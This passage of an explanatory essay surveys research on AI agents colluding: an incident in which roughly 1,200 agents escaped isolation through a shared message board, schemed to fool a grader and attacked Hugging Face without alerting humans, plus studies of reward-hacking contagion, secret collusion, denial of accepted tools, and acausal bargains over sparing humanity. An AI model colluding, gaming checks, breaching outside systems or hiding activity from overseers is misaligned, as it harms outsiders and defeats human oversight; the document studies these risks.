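If current models had a stable common goal of helping AIs, they should protect an AI more readily than a human, and they should keep favouring AIs even when they have to give something up or when others stop doing so. The replication found no significant difference in how readily models protect AIs and humans. Labels lost much of their effect once giving meant a loss for the giver, and changing the example set by the group could reverse the favouritism. Chen's and Del Giudice's experiments had no human group, so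 they can't rule out a separate bias against people. But the experiments that included people found either no bias, when agents were confident that the others were human, or a bias of a few percentage points that mostly disappeared with reasoning.

Group membership seems to have little effect on the newest models in Chen's study. After playing with other copies of itself, GPT-6 Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 replies, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did much the same. However, those copies had also shared equally, so there was no favouritism to imitate. When Chen gave GPT-6 Astra an invented history in which each group favoured its own members, it responded strongly.

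## Do today's AI agents form alliances on their own?

In most of those experiments, researchers decided which agents belonged to which group. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI formed a group that nobody had planned, and some 700 of them joined an attack on another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident in detail. The three researchers, from Redwood Research and the independent AI evaluator METR, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

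OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task names a flaw in a program, and the agent must use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into this way, which the benchmark's developers hadn't intended. Many agents therefore had a task they couldn't complete honestly.

### How the agents found each other

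OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate each from the rest. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, which didn't hide one agent's activity from another. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 realized it could leave short messages there and asked for help.

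Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one of them wrote in its reasoning. By the end of 13 July, the group had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. More than one agent found a way to set up a board, since other agents had created a less popular one about five hours earlier, as Wijk and colleagues mention in a footnote.

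Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed that a grader would check their records and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Most of the cooperation that followed was an attempt to fool this grader. OpenAI apparently ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by just submitting the flags.

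This effort led to the attack. The agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because private files there might show how the grader worked. On 10 July, one agent found working login details for the site and posted them on the board. When another way of getting in worked the next day, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to help. More than 90% of those active on the board at the time took part.

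The attack faded after many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same time early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### Assignments, vetoes and signatures

PHASEONE10841 had a limited budget for its run. About ten hours after it started the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and far more budget left, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over. The successor handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from the successor, directly or through other agents.

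The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. An agent could declare itself the owner of a file, call a HOLD to stop others from changing something, or VETO a proposal. Once, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was allowed to write to that location. After checking how the group had handled an earlier case, the teammate announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner thanked it on returning.

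These rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had overwritten shared work despite its HOLD, and wondered whether the culprit was reckless or malicious.

Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents responded by adopting digital signatures. Each published a key along with its name, so others could check that later messages came from whoever had published that key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The scheme couldn't show that the original owner of a name was trustworthy, and at least one agent appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

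Signatures solve only a small part of the problem of trust between AIs, because they prove who made a promise but not whether it is sincere. The agents had little need for such proof, since few had anything to gain by cheating the others.

### Why some agents gave up their own runs

Some experiments on the testing system could crash the agent that ran them. One agent volunteered to run such an experiment, promised to report the result, and then sent no more messages. Within minutes, other agents concluded that it was permanently gone and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment.

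The successor assigned some agents as recruiters. They looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and persuaded them to take the risk. One recruit agreed but tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told the recruit that it had no score left to lose and that the results would "save hundreds", and asked it to honour its commitment. The recruit wrote that its instinct was not to throw away its remaining budget, but it appears to have gone ahead. Other agents even persuaded one with a very large budget to end its run early.

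Many of these volunteers had seen a flag they hadn't earned and expected the grader to notice, so they believed they had already ruined their own chances. Giving up such a small chance of passing doesn't require much altruism. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.01 expected passes and adds 3 for the others, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 1/300 of its own.

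Agents with more to lose were sometimes less generous. One agent was the first to suggest a type of risky experiment, but it removed its own version minutes before finishing because it decided the information wasn't worth the added risk of failing.

### Stated motives, and silence towards humans

An AI classifier sorted the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It found that 97 wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records. Another agent had assigned 25 of the 100 to the work, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

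The attack therefore mostly appealed to the agents' own interest in passing. They showed their concern for each other more clearly elsewhere on the board, where they often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The investigators saw no sign that agents tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." But another agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. One agent also asked the board for permission to email a real researcher about access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as manipulation of an outsider.

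A search of all the records found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority.

None of the 1,200 agents reported the group. If each had had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of no reports would have been less than one in 100,000. Either the true rate was far lower or the agents' decisions weren't independent, and both are likely among near-copies. This weakens Drexler's hope that a single defector would ruin a large plot, although nobody had assigned these agents to catch the others or offered them a reward for it.

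### What the incident can't settle

About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had very similar aims. If one agent found a general way to cheat, the others could use it too, and none of them had to fail for another to pass. The incident is therefore strong evidence that near-copies can organize themselves when their interests barely conflict, but much weaker evidence about whether rivals with incompatible goals would ally.

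The agents may also have learned this behaviour. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, and OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorized message boards during training from May. An agent with this background might treat another agent's request as an instruction. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test this explanation because they had agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how the behaviour arose.

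The investigators' account relies heavily on AI analysis because the records were too long for people to read in full. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though other copies of it had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They warn that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated or make the agents' motives look better than they were. They didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

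Even with these limits, the agents' behaviour counts as collusion, because the people responsible for them had tried to keep them apart. It was also an alliance, because the agents coordinated against an outside company. They were trying to pass a test and treated the people they harmed as largely irrelevant to it. The published account contains no evidence that they saw humans as a common enemy.

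### How cheating spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on a simpler form of group misconduct, with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which contained a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could fail the test honestly, report the fault, or cheat.

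In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' work. It usually marked each program as accepted or rejected. These are the results for the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, from several of the experiments:

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked accepted | 94% |
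| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, and a teammate's warning | 20% |

An agent that copies a teammate's cheat isn't necessarily being loyal. In these experiments, cheating didn't help the teammate the agent had learned from. Agents may have cheated simply because the record showed them a method that worked when every honest program failed, and because the word "accepted" suggested that the rule didn't really apply.

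One sentence in the instructions was enough to produce this second effect. When agents working alone read that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. A message from the cheater recommending its approach made no difference.

The agents showed some sign of social influence. All 84 copied an accepted cheat when the record attributed it to a teammate, compared with 72 of 84 when the record attributed it to the agent's own earlier attempt. But that gap is small, and in another experiment it made no difference whether a cheat came from an accepted teammate or from nobody in particular.

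Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated from the start. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, every agent followed the rule.

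In a smaller experiment, the habit carried over within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39%. This influence may therefore depend on what an agent still has in memory.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Developers can evidently train models to resist this kind of pressure, though the models may rank differently in other settings. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

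The experiments help explain why agents joined the attack on Hugging Face so readily. An agent new to the board saw hundreds of others breaking the rules and found methods it could copy, whether or not it felt any solidarity with them.

### When someone offers a secret partnership

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) tested whether agents would agree to team up against other players. One of their games was Liar's Bar, a bluffing game in which players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. The next player can challenge the claim, and losing a challenge raises a player's risk of elimination.

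The researchers offered an agent one of two tools, either a private channel to a partner or secret hints for the pair, and told it that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, who could also refuse. Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused.

Several of these alliances failed because the models invited partners that refused. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of secret hints but invited Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be its partner 97% of the time. Claude turned down every invitation, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

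Refusals were much less firm than they looked. When the offer still described a private tool for two players but didn't mention unfairness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time. Four newer models were sensitive to wording too:

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Hints, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
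| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Under neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply agreeing to everything. Using a private channel in a bluffing game might seem to be within the rules, but the neutral results still matter because anyone trying to recruit an AI into a plot would presumably choose the neutral wording.

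Models accepted less often when the offer raised explicit ethical concerns. The larger models in the main experiment then accepted at most 16% of the time, though three of the four smallest still accepted more than half the time. Removing the instruction to maximize points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints from 100% to 14% but left its acceptance of the channel at 100%.

Once partners had a private channel, they used it against the other players. They shared their hidden cards in about 80% of messages and agreed not to challenge each other in 74%. The share of claims they challenged fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score tripled. Only four small models played these full games, so the newer models might use the channel differently.

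Zeng and Rudzicz also asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. The models almost always told the truth when the questioner could check the record. When the questioner could see only the model's own report, both OpenAI models sometimes denied accepting a secret tool, and Claude Sonnet 5 always did. But Sonnet 5 usually denied accepting fair tools too, so it wasn't hiding only its alliances. Claude Opus 5 never denied accepting either kind of tool.

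These pairs resemble an alliance between rivals more closely than the agents on OpenAI's message board do. The players were competing, they had to choose whom to shut out, and partners often came from different companies. But the researchers supplied both the idea of an alliance and the means to carry it out. The excluded players were also AIs, so the experiment provides no evidence of AIs siding with each other against people.

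### Private channels without an invitation

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) put agents in teams that worked towards a shared goal, such as assigning software tasks to the right people. They then opened a private channel between two randomly chosen members, without suggesting a use for it or giving the pair a reason to favour each other.

The researchers measured each agent's regret, which is how much more reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. For agent *i*,

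regret of *i* = best reward available to *i* − reward *i* received

The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's average regret. For example, if each of the other agents could have earned 4 more points and each agent in the pair only 1 more, the pair's advantage is 3. A separate language model also rated the agents' conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

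The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested. This is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, since 11 or more would show a rise about a third of the time if rises and falls were equally likely without one. The average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true average could easily be zero.

The conversation ratings rose reliably, but only by about half a point, and the increase may not reflect any wish to collude. In one message that the researchers present as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests they avoid duplicating work. This is ordinary teamwork, except that nobody else could see it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another way to communicate.

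GPT-4.1 mini gained a significant advantage in more thorough testing, but the researchers chose it for that testing because it had already shown a large effect. Larger models generally gained less from the channel than smaller ones. Telling the two agents to maximize their joint reward produced collusion most clearly. The conversation rating rose by at least a point in 15 of the 19 models with that instruction, compared with two without it.

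Agents willing to collude still needed some power over the outcome. In a simulated hospital system, pairs that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while pairs of ordinary departments often failed. More aggressive instructions didn't help much. In tests with one model, simply asking the agents to maximize their pair's reward gave the pair a bigger advantage than telling them to deceive and manipulate the others.

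### Why a cartel is harder to hold together

People, like the AIs in Drexler's argument, collude more easily when there are few of them and they deal with each other repeatedly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) draws on market research to add that collusion is easier when newcomers can't easily join, members can punish cheating, and outside oversight is weak. The group on OpenAI's message board had weak oversight but met few of the other conditions. It had over a thousand members, any agent that found the board could join, and there is little sign that anyone was punished for breaking its rules.

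It held together anyway because its members had little reason to betray each other. A company in a price-fixing cartel can win customers by secretly undercutting its partners, but an agent on the board gained nothing by keeping the others from passing. Two superintelligences dividing the universe would be much more like the cartel, because anything one kept would be unavailable to the other.

Agents in Colosseum mostly didn't exploit the rest of their team when they were given only a private channel, which by itself gave them no reason to. Most models did gang up on other players when they could in Liar's Bar, where a player could win only if the others lost.

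In several of these cases, signs of approval also made agents more willing to break a rule or take an unfair advantage. These signs included a label saying "accepted", a neutral description and the example of hundreds of peers. Objections often worked if they came early enough. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. On the message board, a single veto stopped the email to the researcher, but by the time most agents saw the attack on Hugging Face, it already looked like normal behaviour.

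When an offer mentioned that an evaluator could see the decision, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the unfair hints 36% of the time, down from 68%. But it still accepted every neutral offer, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused neutral offers even when the evaluator couldn't see its decision. Models may respond to signs of a test more than to the chance of getting caught.

Governments often break up cartels by rewarding the first member to confess. In 2016, the truck maker MAN avoided a European fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel, while several of its partners only had their fines reduced. Idowu and colleagues propose a similar scheme for AIs, in which the first agent to report a plot would escape punishment and keep or increase its reward.

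Such a scheme might work less well on copies of one model. Suppose ten agents each get 1 point if they all keep quiet, but if any of them report, the first to do so gets 5 points and the rest get nothing. An agent that expects the other nine to stay silent regardless of what it does should report. But if it expects identical copies to act as it does, it should keep quiet, because if all ten tried to report first, each would get only half a point on average.

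## Could an AI cooperate with agents it has never observed?

Ten copies of one model might all keep quiet about a plot without communicating, because each treats its own choice as evidence of what the others will do. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the same reasoning could extend to agents in parts of the universe that no signal from Earth will ever reach. If they are right, a superintelligence might consider what those distant agents want, which could affect whether it spares people.

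### Hofstadter's letter

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described the basic idea in 1983. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version of Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without talking to each other. Replying C gives each of the other 19 people $2, while replying D gives the person replying $5. Everyone cares only about their own money. Each person earns more by replying D, whatever the others do, but everyone gets $5 if all twenty reply D and $38 if all twenty reply C.

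Hofstadter argued for cooperating. If the participants are all rational and have the same information, correct reasoning should lead them all to the same answer. He compared this to dividing 507 by 13. A schoolchild works out the answer rather than choosing it, and anyone else who divides correctly also gets 39. He used the term superrationality for choosing on the assumption that similar reasoners facing the same choice will choose alike.

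The participants don't have to be identical. If replying C makes each of the others more likely to reply C by *d*, the expected gain is 19 × $2 × *d*, or $38*d*, and the cost is $5, so replying C is worthwhile if *d* is above about 13%.

The condition is easier to see with two agents. Suppose that helping costs an agent 1 and that the other agent's help is worth 3 to it. Let *p* be the chance that the other helps if the first agent helps, and *q* the chance that it helps if the first doesn't. Helping is worth 3*p* − 1 and not helping is worth 3*q*, so helping pays when

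*p* − *q* > 1/3

Whether the first agent gains by helping depends on how much more likely the other agent is to help if it is helped, not on how helpful it is in general. If the other agent would help 90% of the time in response to help and 80% of the time otherwise, the first agent loses 0.7 by helping. If the chances are 50% and 10%, the first agent gains 0.2, even though the other agent is much less likely to help.

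### Who accepts this reasoning

Whether an AI would reason this way depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to turn beliefs and preferences into choices. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes the two main competing theories. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes, while causal decision theory does the same but holds fixed everything outside the agent's control.

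The first agent can't control whether the other helps, so causal decision theory treats the chance of that as fixed at *x*. Helping is then worth 3*x* − 1 and not helping is worth 3*x*, so under causal decision theory the agent should never help. A causal decision theorist can agree that *p* is greater than *q*, but would hold that deciding to help is only evidence about the other agent and doesn't make it more likely to help.

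Under evidential decision theory, superrational cooperation is rational whenever the correlation between the agents' decisions is strong enough. The same is true under functional decision theory, in which an agent treats similar agents as running the same computation and chooses the best output for that computation. Several related theories also support such cooperation, including some revised versions of causal decision theory.

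Philosophers usually test these theories on Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. You then choose between taking the closed box alone and taking it along with a second box containing $1,000. Evidential and functional decision theorists take only the closed box, while causal decision theorists take both because the prediction has already been made. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured taking both boxes and 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

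The best-known objection to evidential reasoning involves a hypothetical gene that makes people likely to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum reduces the death rate from 99% to 89% among people with the gene and from 11% to 8% among those without it. But gum-chewers die far more often overall, because most of them have the gene. Simple evidential reasoning seems to recommend avoiding gum because chewing it is evidence of having the gene, even though chewing lowers the risk of death either way.

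Oesterheld replies that the gene produces this correlation, whereas superrational cooperation relies on agents reasoning alike. Some decision theories, including functional decision theory, recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a copy.

Even a causal decision theorist would sometimes commit to cooperating. If it learned that someone would copy it tonight and make the copies play Hofstadter's game tomorrow, it would commit today, because that would cause all the copies to cooperate. A superintelligence that started out with causal decision theory might therefore rewrite itself to cooperate with its future copies. But it would have no such reason to cooperate with distant aliens, since nothing it does now can affect how they think.

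In a comment on *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions*, Anthony DiGiovanni makes a similar distinction and suggests that selection would work against acausal reasoning where it puts agents at a disadvantage. It is therefore still unclear what kind of decision theory a superintelligence would settle on, and much of the argument depends on this.

### When knowing more makes cooperation harder

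Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who can predict almost perfectly how people reply to Hofstadter's letter. When you bring in your reply, which says C, the postal worker tells you that 18 of the other 19 people will reply D. Your own choice now gives almost no new evidence about theirs, so you might as well switch to D. The others hear similar predictions and do the same. Everyone would also switch to D if they heard that everyone else had chosen C.

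Some theorists would avoid this trap by making an AI updateless. An updateless agent does what it would have committed to doing before it got the information. If all twenty participants reasoned this way, they would stick with C whatever the postal worker told them. An agent that was not updateless would have less reason to cooperate the more it learned about its partners' choices, and a superintelligence would presumably learn a lot about everyone near it.

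### Cooperation across large worlds

Oesterheld doesn't expect superrationality to matter much among people on Earth, because they rarely think similarly enough and usually have better evidence about each other. He applies it to the universe as a whole, which may be vast or even infinite. A universe that large would probably contain huge numbers of civilizations that can never interact, and some of their members would think about these problems in similar ways.

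For example, an agent that cares only about reducing suffering might live in a world with little suffering left. It could reduce suffering slightly more, which is worth 1 to it, or it could build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere with broader tastes. An art lover in another world might be surrounded by art and misery that would be easy to relieve. Both would be much better off if each served the other's goal, and each agent's decision to do so is evidence that the other will too.

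Two agents that never observe each other can't check whether the other has helped. Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* points out that a player facing its own copy doesn't need to check either, as long as it knows beforehand that the copy reasons as it does. An agent also doesn't have to receive help from the same agents it helps. It might help a civilization that can do nothing in return, because this makes it more likely that others in a similar position will help the agent.

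Not every AI could cooperate with agents it has never observed. An AI that cares only about its own reward signal, for instance, gains nothing from events in another galaxy. The agents must also have different goals, or they would have nothing to exchange, and they need some idea of what the others want.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, works out when such cooperation pays. With enough agents, what an agent does in its own small part of the universe hardly affects its total. It must instead compare what it gains when agents with other goals help it with what it loses when agents that share its goal spend resources helping others. With just two goals, the condition is

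*q* × *G* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

where *q* is the share of other agents that the agent believes have the other goal, *G* is what it gains when one of them helps, and *C* is what it loses when an agent with its own goal helps.

Suppose there are a billion agents, of which 60% want paperclips and 40% want staples. Any of them can give up 1 unit of what it wants to make 3 units of what the other group wants. Suppose also that one paperclip-maker's decision to help makes every other agent 1 percentage point more likely to help. About 6 million other paperclip-makers then give up 1 paperclip each, but 4 million staple-makers make 3 paperclips each. The net gain is about 6 million paperclips, far more than the one the first agent gave up. Even a weak correlation is enough to justify helping because it affects so many agents. But if fewer than a quarter of the others wanted staples, the paperclip-maker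 would do better not to help.

Uncertainty can also shrink the gains quickly. In one of Treutlein's examples, where extra resources are worth less and less to each side, the gains are roughly proportional to the square of *q*, so halving an agent's estimate of how common the other goal is would cut its gains to about a quarter.

### Choosing terms without talking

Distant agents would also have to settle on terms without negotiating. Treutlein gives an example in which Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goal is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's goal has diminishing returns in each place, so *x* units spent in one place are worth √(2*x*) to him. If each spends only on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.2. If each spends 2 units on Bob's goal and the rest on Alice's, Alice gets 11 and Bob gets 4.

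Both also do better than before if each spends 1.5 units on Bob's goal, which gives Alice 12 and Bob about 3.5. Treutlein proves that any outcome everyone prefers to selfishness can be stable, meaning that each agent's choice is its best one given what that choice implies about the others' choices. So Alice and Bob can't work out which deal to expect from stability alone.

Treutlein suggests that they might both think of the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. Here it would give Alice about 11.3 and Bob about 3.8. It could serve as a Schelling point because it follows from a few simple principles. But it depends on what would happen without a deal, which is hard to define for agents that never bargain.

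Superintelligences might do better by simulating each other in detail. People often call this acausal trade, though the term can also cover any cooperation between agents that can't communicate and instead reason about what the other would do. Treutlein thinks humans might manage the simpler kind of cooperation based on similarity, but that probably only superhuman AIs could trade through mutual simulation. He sees no sharp line between the two. The Center on Long-Term Risk published Oesterheld's paper, but according to its *Overview* of the subject, cooperation in large worlds isn't one of its current research priorities.

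### An AI that might be taking a test

Several writers have hoped that reasoning of this kind would persuade an AI to spare people. Alexey Turchin's *Message to any future AI* and *Epistle to the Successor* are open letters to a future AI that give it self-interested reasons to leave humanity alone.

Matolcsi (2024) makes the most detailed proposal, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If some civilizations like ours build a superintelligence that shares their goals and go on to settle a large part of the universe, they could run many convincing simulations of worlds where a young AI is about to take over. If the AI in a simulation spares its humans and, before it becomes clever enough to see through the simulation, binds itself never to harm them, the civilization gives it ten planets in the real universe.

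An AI that takes over our world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. If it spares humans, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is a simulation. If it values planets equally, it should spare humans when it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven. The proposal isn't really a trick, despite the title, because people in the lucky worlds would actually give up planets to save people in the unlucky ones.

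The same calculation works with smaller numbers. Suppose sparing humans takes a billionth of an AI's resources and passing a test would gain it a millionth. On average, the AI does better by sparing them if the chance of such a test is greater than one in a thousand.

The AI could give up more than a billionth of what it can reach by leaving Earth habitable. Doing so might slow its expansion, and some galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Matolcsi estimates that if aliens are also expanding, a year's delay could lose the AI up to a hundred-millionth of everything within reach. The chance of a test would then have to exceed one in a hundred for sparing Earth to be worthwhile.

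But some testers might instead reward AIs that don't spare humans. An AI that had destroyed its own makers might reward young AIs for doing the same, or aliens might want to find out which AIs are ruthless enough to be useful. If these testers also offer a millionth, their offers weaken or remove the reason to spare humans. The last column below shows the AI's expected gain from sparing humans, assuming it still means giving up a billionth.

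| Chance of a test that rewards sparing humans | Chance of a test that rewards the opposite | Expected gain, in billionths of its resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 9 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4 |
| 1% | 0.95% | −0.5 |
| 1% | 2% | −11 |

In the third row, the AI no longer benefits overall from sparing humans, although tests that reward sparing them are still more likely than tests that punish it. In the last row, the AI would have a reason to harm humans even if it gave up nothing by leaving them alone. The result depends on the difference between two probabilities, and nobody knows how to estimate either.

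Matolcsi's best answer is that the descendants of humans have an obvious reason to simulate Earth and offer something in exchange for its survival, while most other simulators don't care what happens to people here. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, gains nothing from human deaths on a distant planet, so it has little reason to offer anything for them. This makes the first row more plausible than the last, but doesn't rule out simulators who want something else.

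A commenter suggested that a victorious AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that it was free to do as it liked. Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with providing the rewards. Some people would give up much more than one planet to save Earth, and an AI that valued all planets equally wouldn't match them.

But people might not keep the promise once the danger had passed. Wei Dai compared it to a child's promise to spend a future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult who had solemnly made that promise as a child probably would spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune on action figures. He later agreed that nobody should make a firm commitment before understanding the risks of acausal trade, including blackmail.

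Even if the AI accepted the deal, it might kill billions of people while taking over. Matolcsi would give it fewer planets in proportion to the deaths, but losing a few planets would matter little to an AI racing a rival for the whole universe. The AI might also scan people's brains and run them as software. Matolcsi would give only two planets for that, but it could take the AI fewer resources.

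### The cosmic host

The simulators and distant traders could also have their own rules. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that norms may exist based on the preferences or agreements of a "cosmic host", roughly the most powerful civilizations or AIs in existence. He argues that people may have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects these norms.

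A superintelligence might spare humans if the host's norms protected weaker species. But Bostrom doesn't assume that the host would put humans first. It might even approve of a superintelligence that gave people less than they wanted. He warns that it may be selfish and unwise to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth, or to insist that human norms take precedence.

*What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026) questions assumptions behind the idea, including those about how advanced AIs would be motivated, whether aliens would be rational and want to expand, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. If such minds didn't, there might be several hosts with incompatible norms, and an AI would have to guess which to obey.

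### Soares's objection

Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares, who argued in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) that people mistake superrational cooperation for friendliness. An AI that wants paperclips would cooperate with a similar AI to get more paperclips. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock would do the same thing whatever the AI did.

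Soares thinks humans would usually be in the position of the rock. Suppose people have an AI locked in a box and think there is a 50% chance that it would share half the universe with them if they released it. That is a quarter of the universe on average, which might be more than they expect to get from the next AI, so they let it out. But they would also release any treacherous AI that looked the same to them. Since the AI's later behaviour makes no difference to whether they release it, *p* − *q* is zero and the AI keeps everything.

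To make a real bargain with an AI, people would have to know whether it would keep its word. Soares expects that anyone who could read an AI's mind that well could instead build one that shared human goals. He also rejects plans to punish simulated AIs, because an agent that gives in to threats invites more of them.

This argument is convincing about direct bargains between people and an AI, but most of it doesn't apply to Matolcsi's proposal. The civilization that gives the reward has its own superintelligence, which can judge whether the simulated AI kept its side of the deal. That civilization also offers rewards instead of threats, and asks for one planet instead of half the universe.

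Soares raised three further problems in their exchange. The first is that success at alignment might be extremely rare among worlds like ours. Someone who can't tell whether a large number is prime might give it a 50% chance, but the number is either prime in every world or in none. Similarly, a 20% chance of success could reflect ignorance about a fact that is the same in almost every world. If success took 75 lucky coin flips, only about one in 40 billion trillion similar worlds would succeed, and those few would lack the resources to save many of the others. Matolcsi replied that the rescuers need only resemble us in a general way, so the relevant worlds could have separated from ours centuries ago.

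The second problem Soares raises is that successful civilizations would have to guess what each AI wanted, since some might make paperclips and others gold obelisks. Matolcsi proposes that each civilization pick an AI to benefit at random from those that could have arisen. If paperclip-makers win in 1% of the failed worlds, they would receive about 1% of the resources given away, so each kind of AI would still face the same exchange rate.

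The third problem is that survivors might have better uses for their resources. Matolcsi thought at least some people, himself included, would be willing to give up some of theirs.

Soares eventually conceded that an AI should be willing to accept such a trade if the simulations were convincing enough. He still expected successful human worlds to have few resources to spare for failed ones, and thought any rescue was more likely to come from generous aliens. Another participant pointed out that the trade can only spread the benefits of success between worlds, so if hardly any civilization solves alignment, few could help the rest.

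### A bargain that leaves humans out

The same reasoning could lead AIs to cooperate with one another, as Yudkowsky expected of his twenty superintelligences, more easily than with humans. Suppose an AI's decision to help raises the chance that another AI helps from 40% to 90%, but raises the chance that humans help only from 50% to 60%, because they can't tell what it has decided. If helping uses 1 unit of resources and being helped provides 3, the AI gains 0.5 units on average by helping the other AI and loses 0.7 by helping humans.

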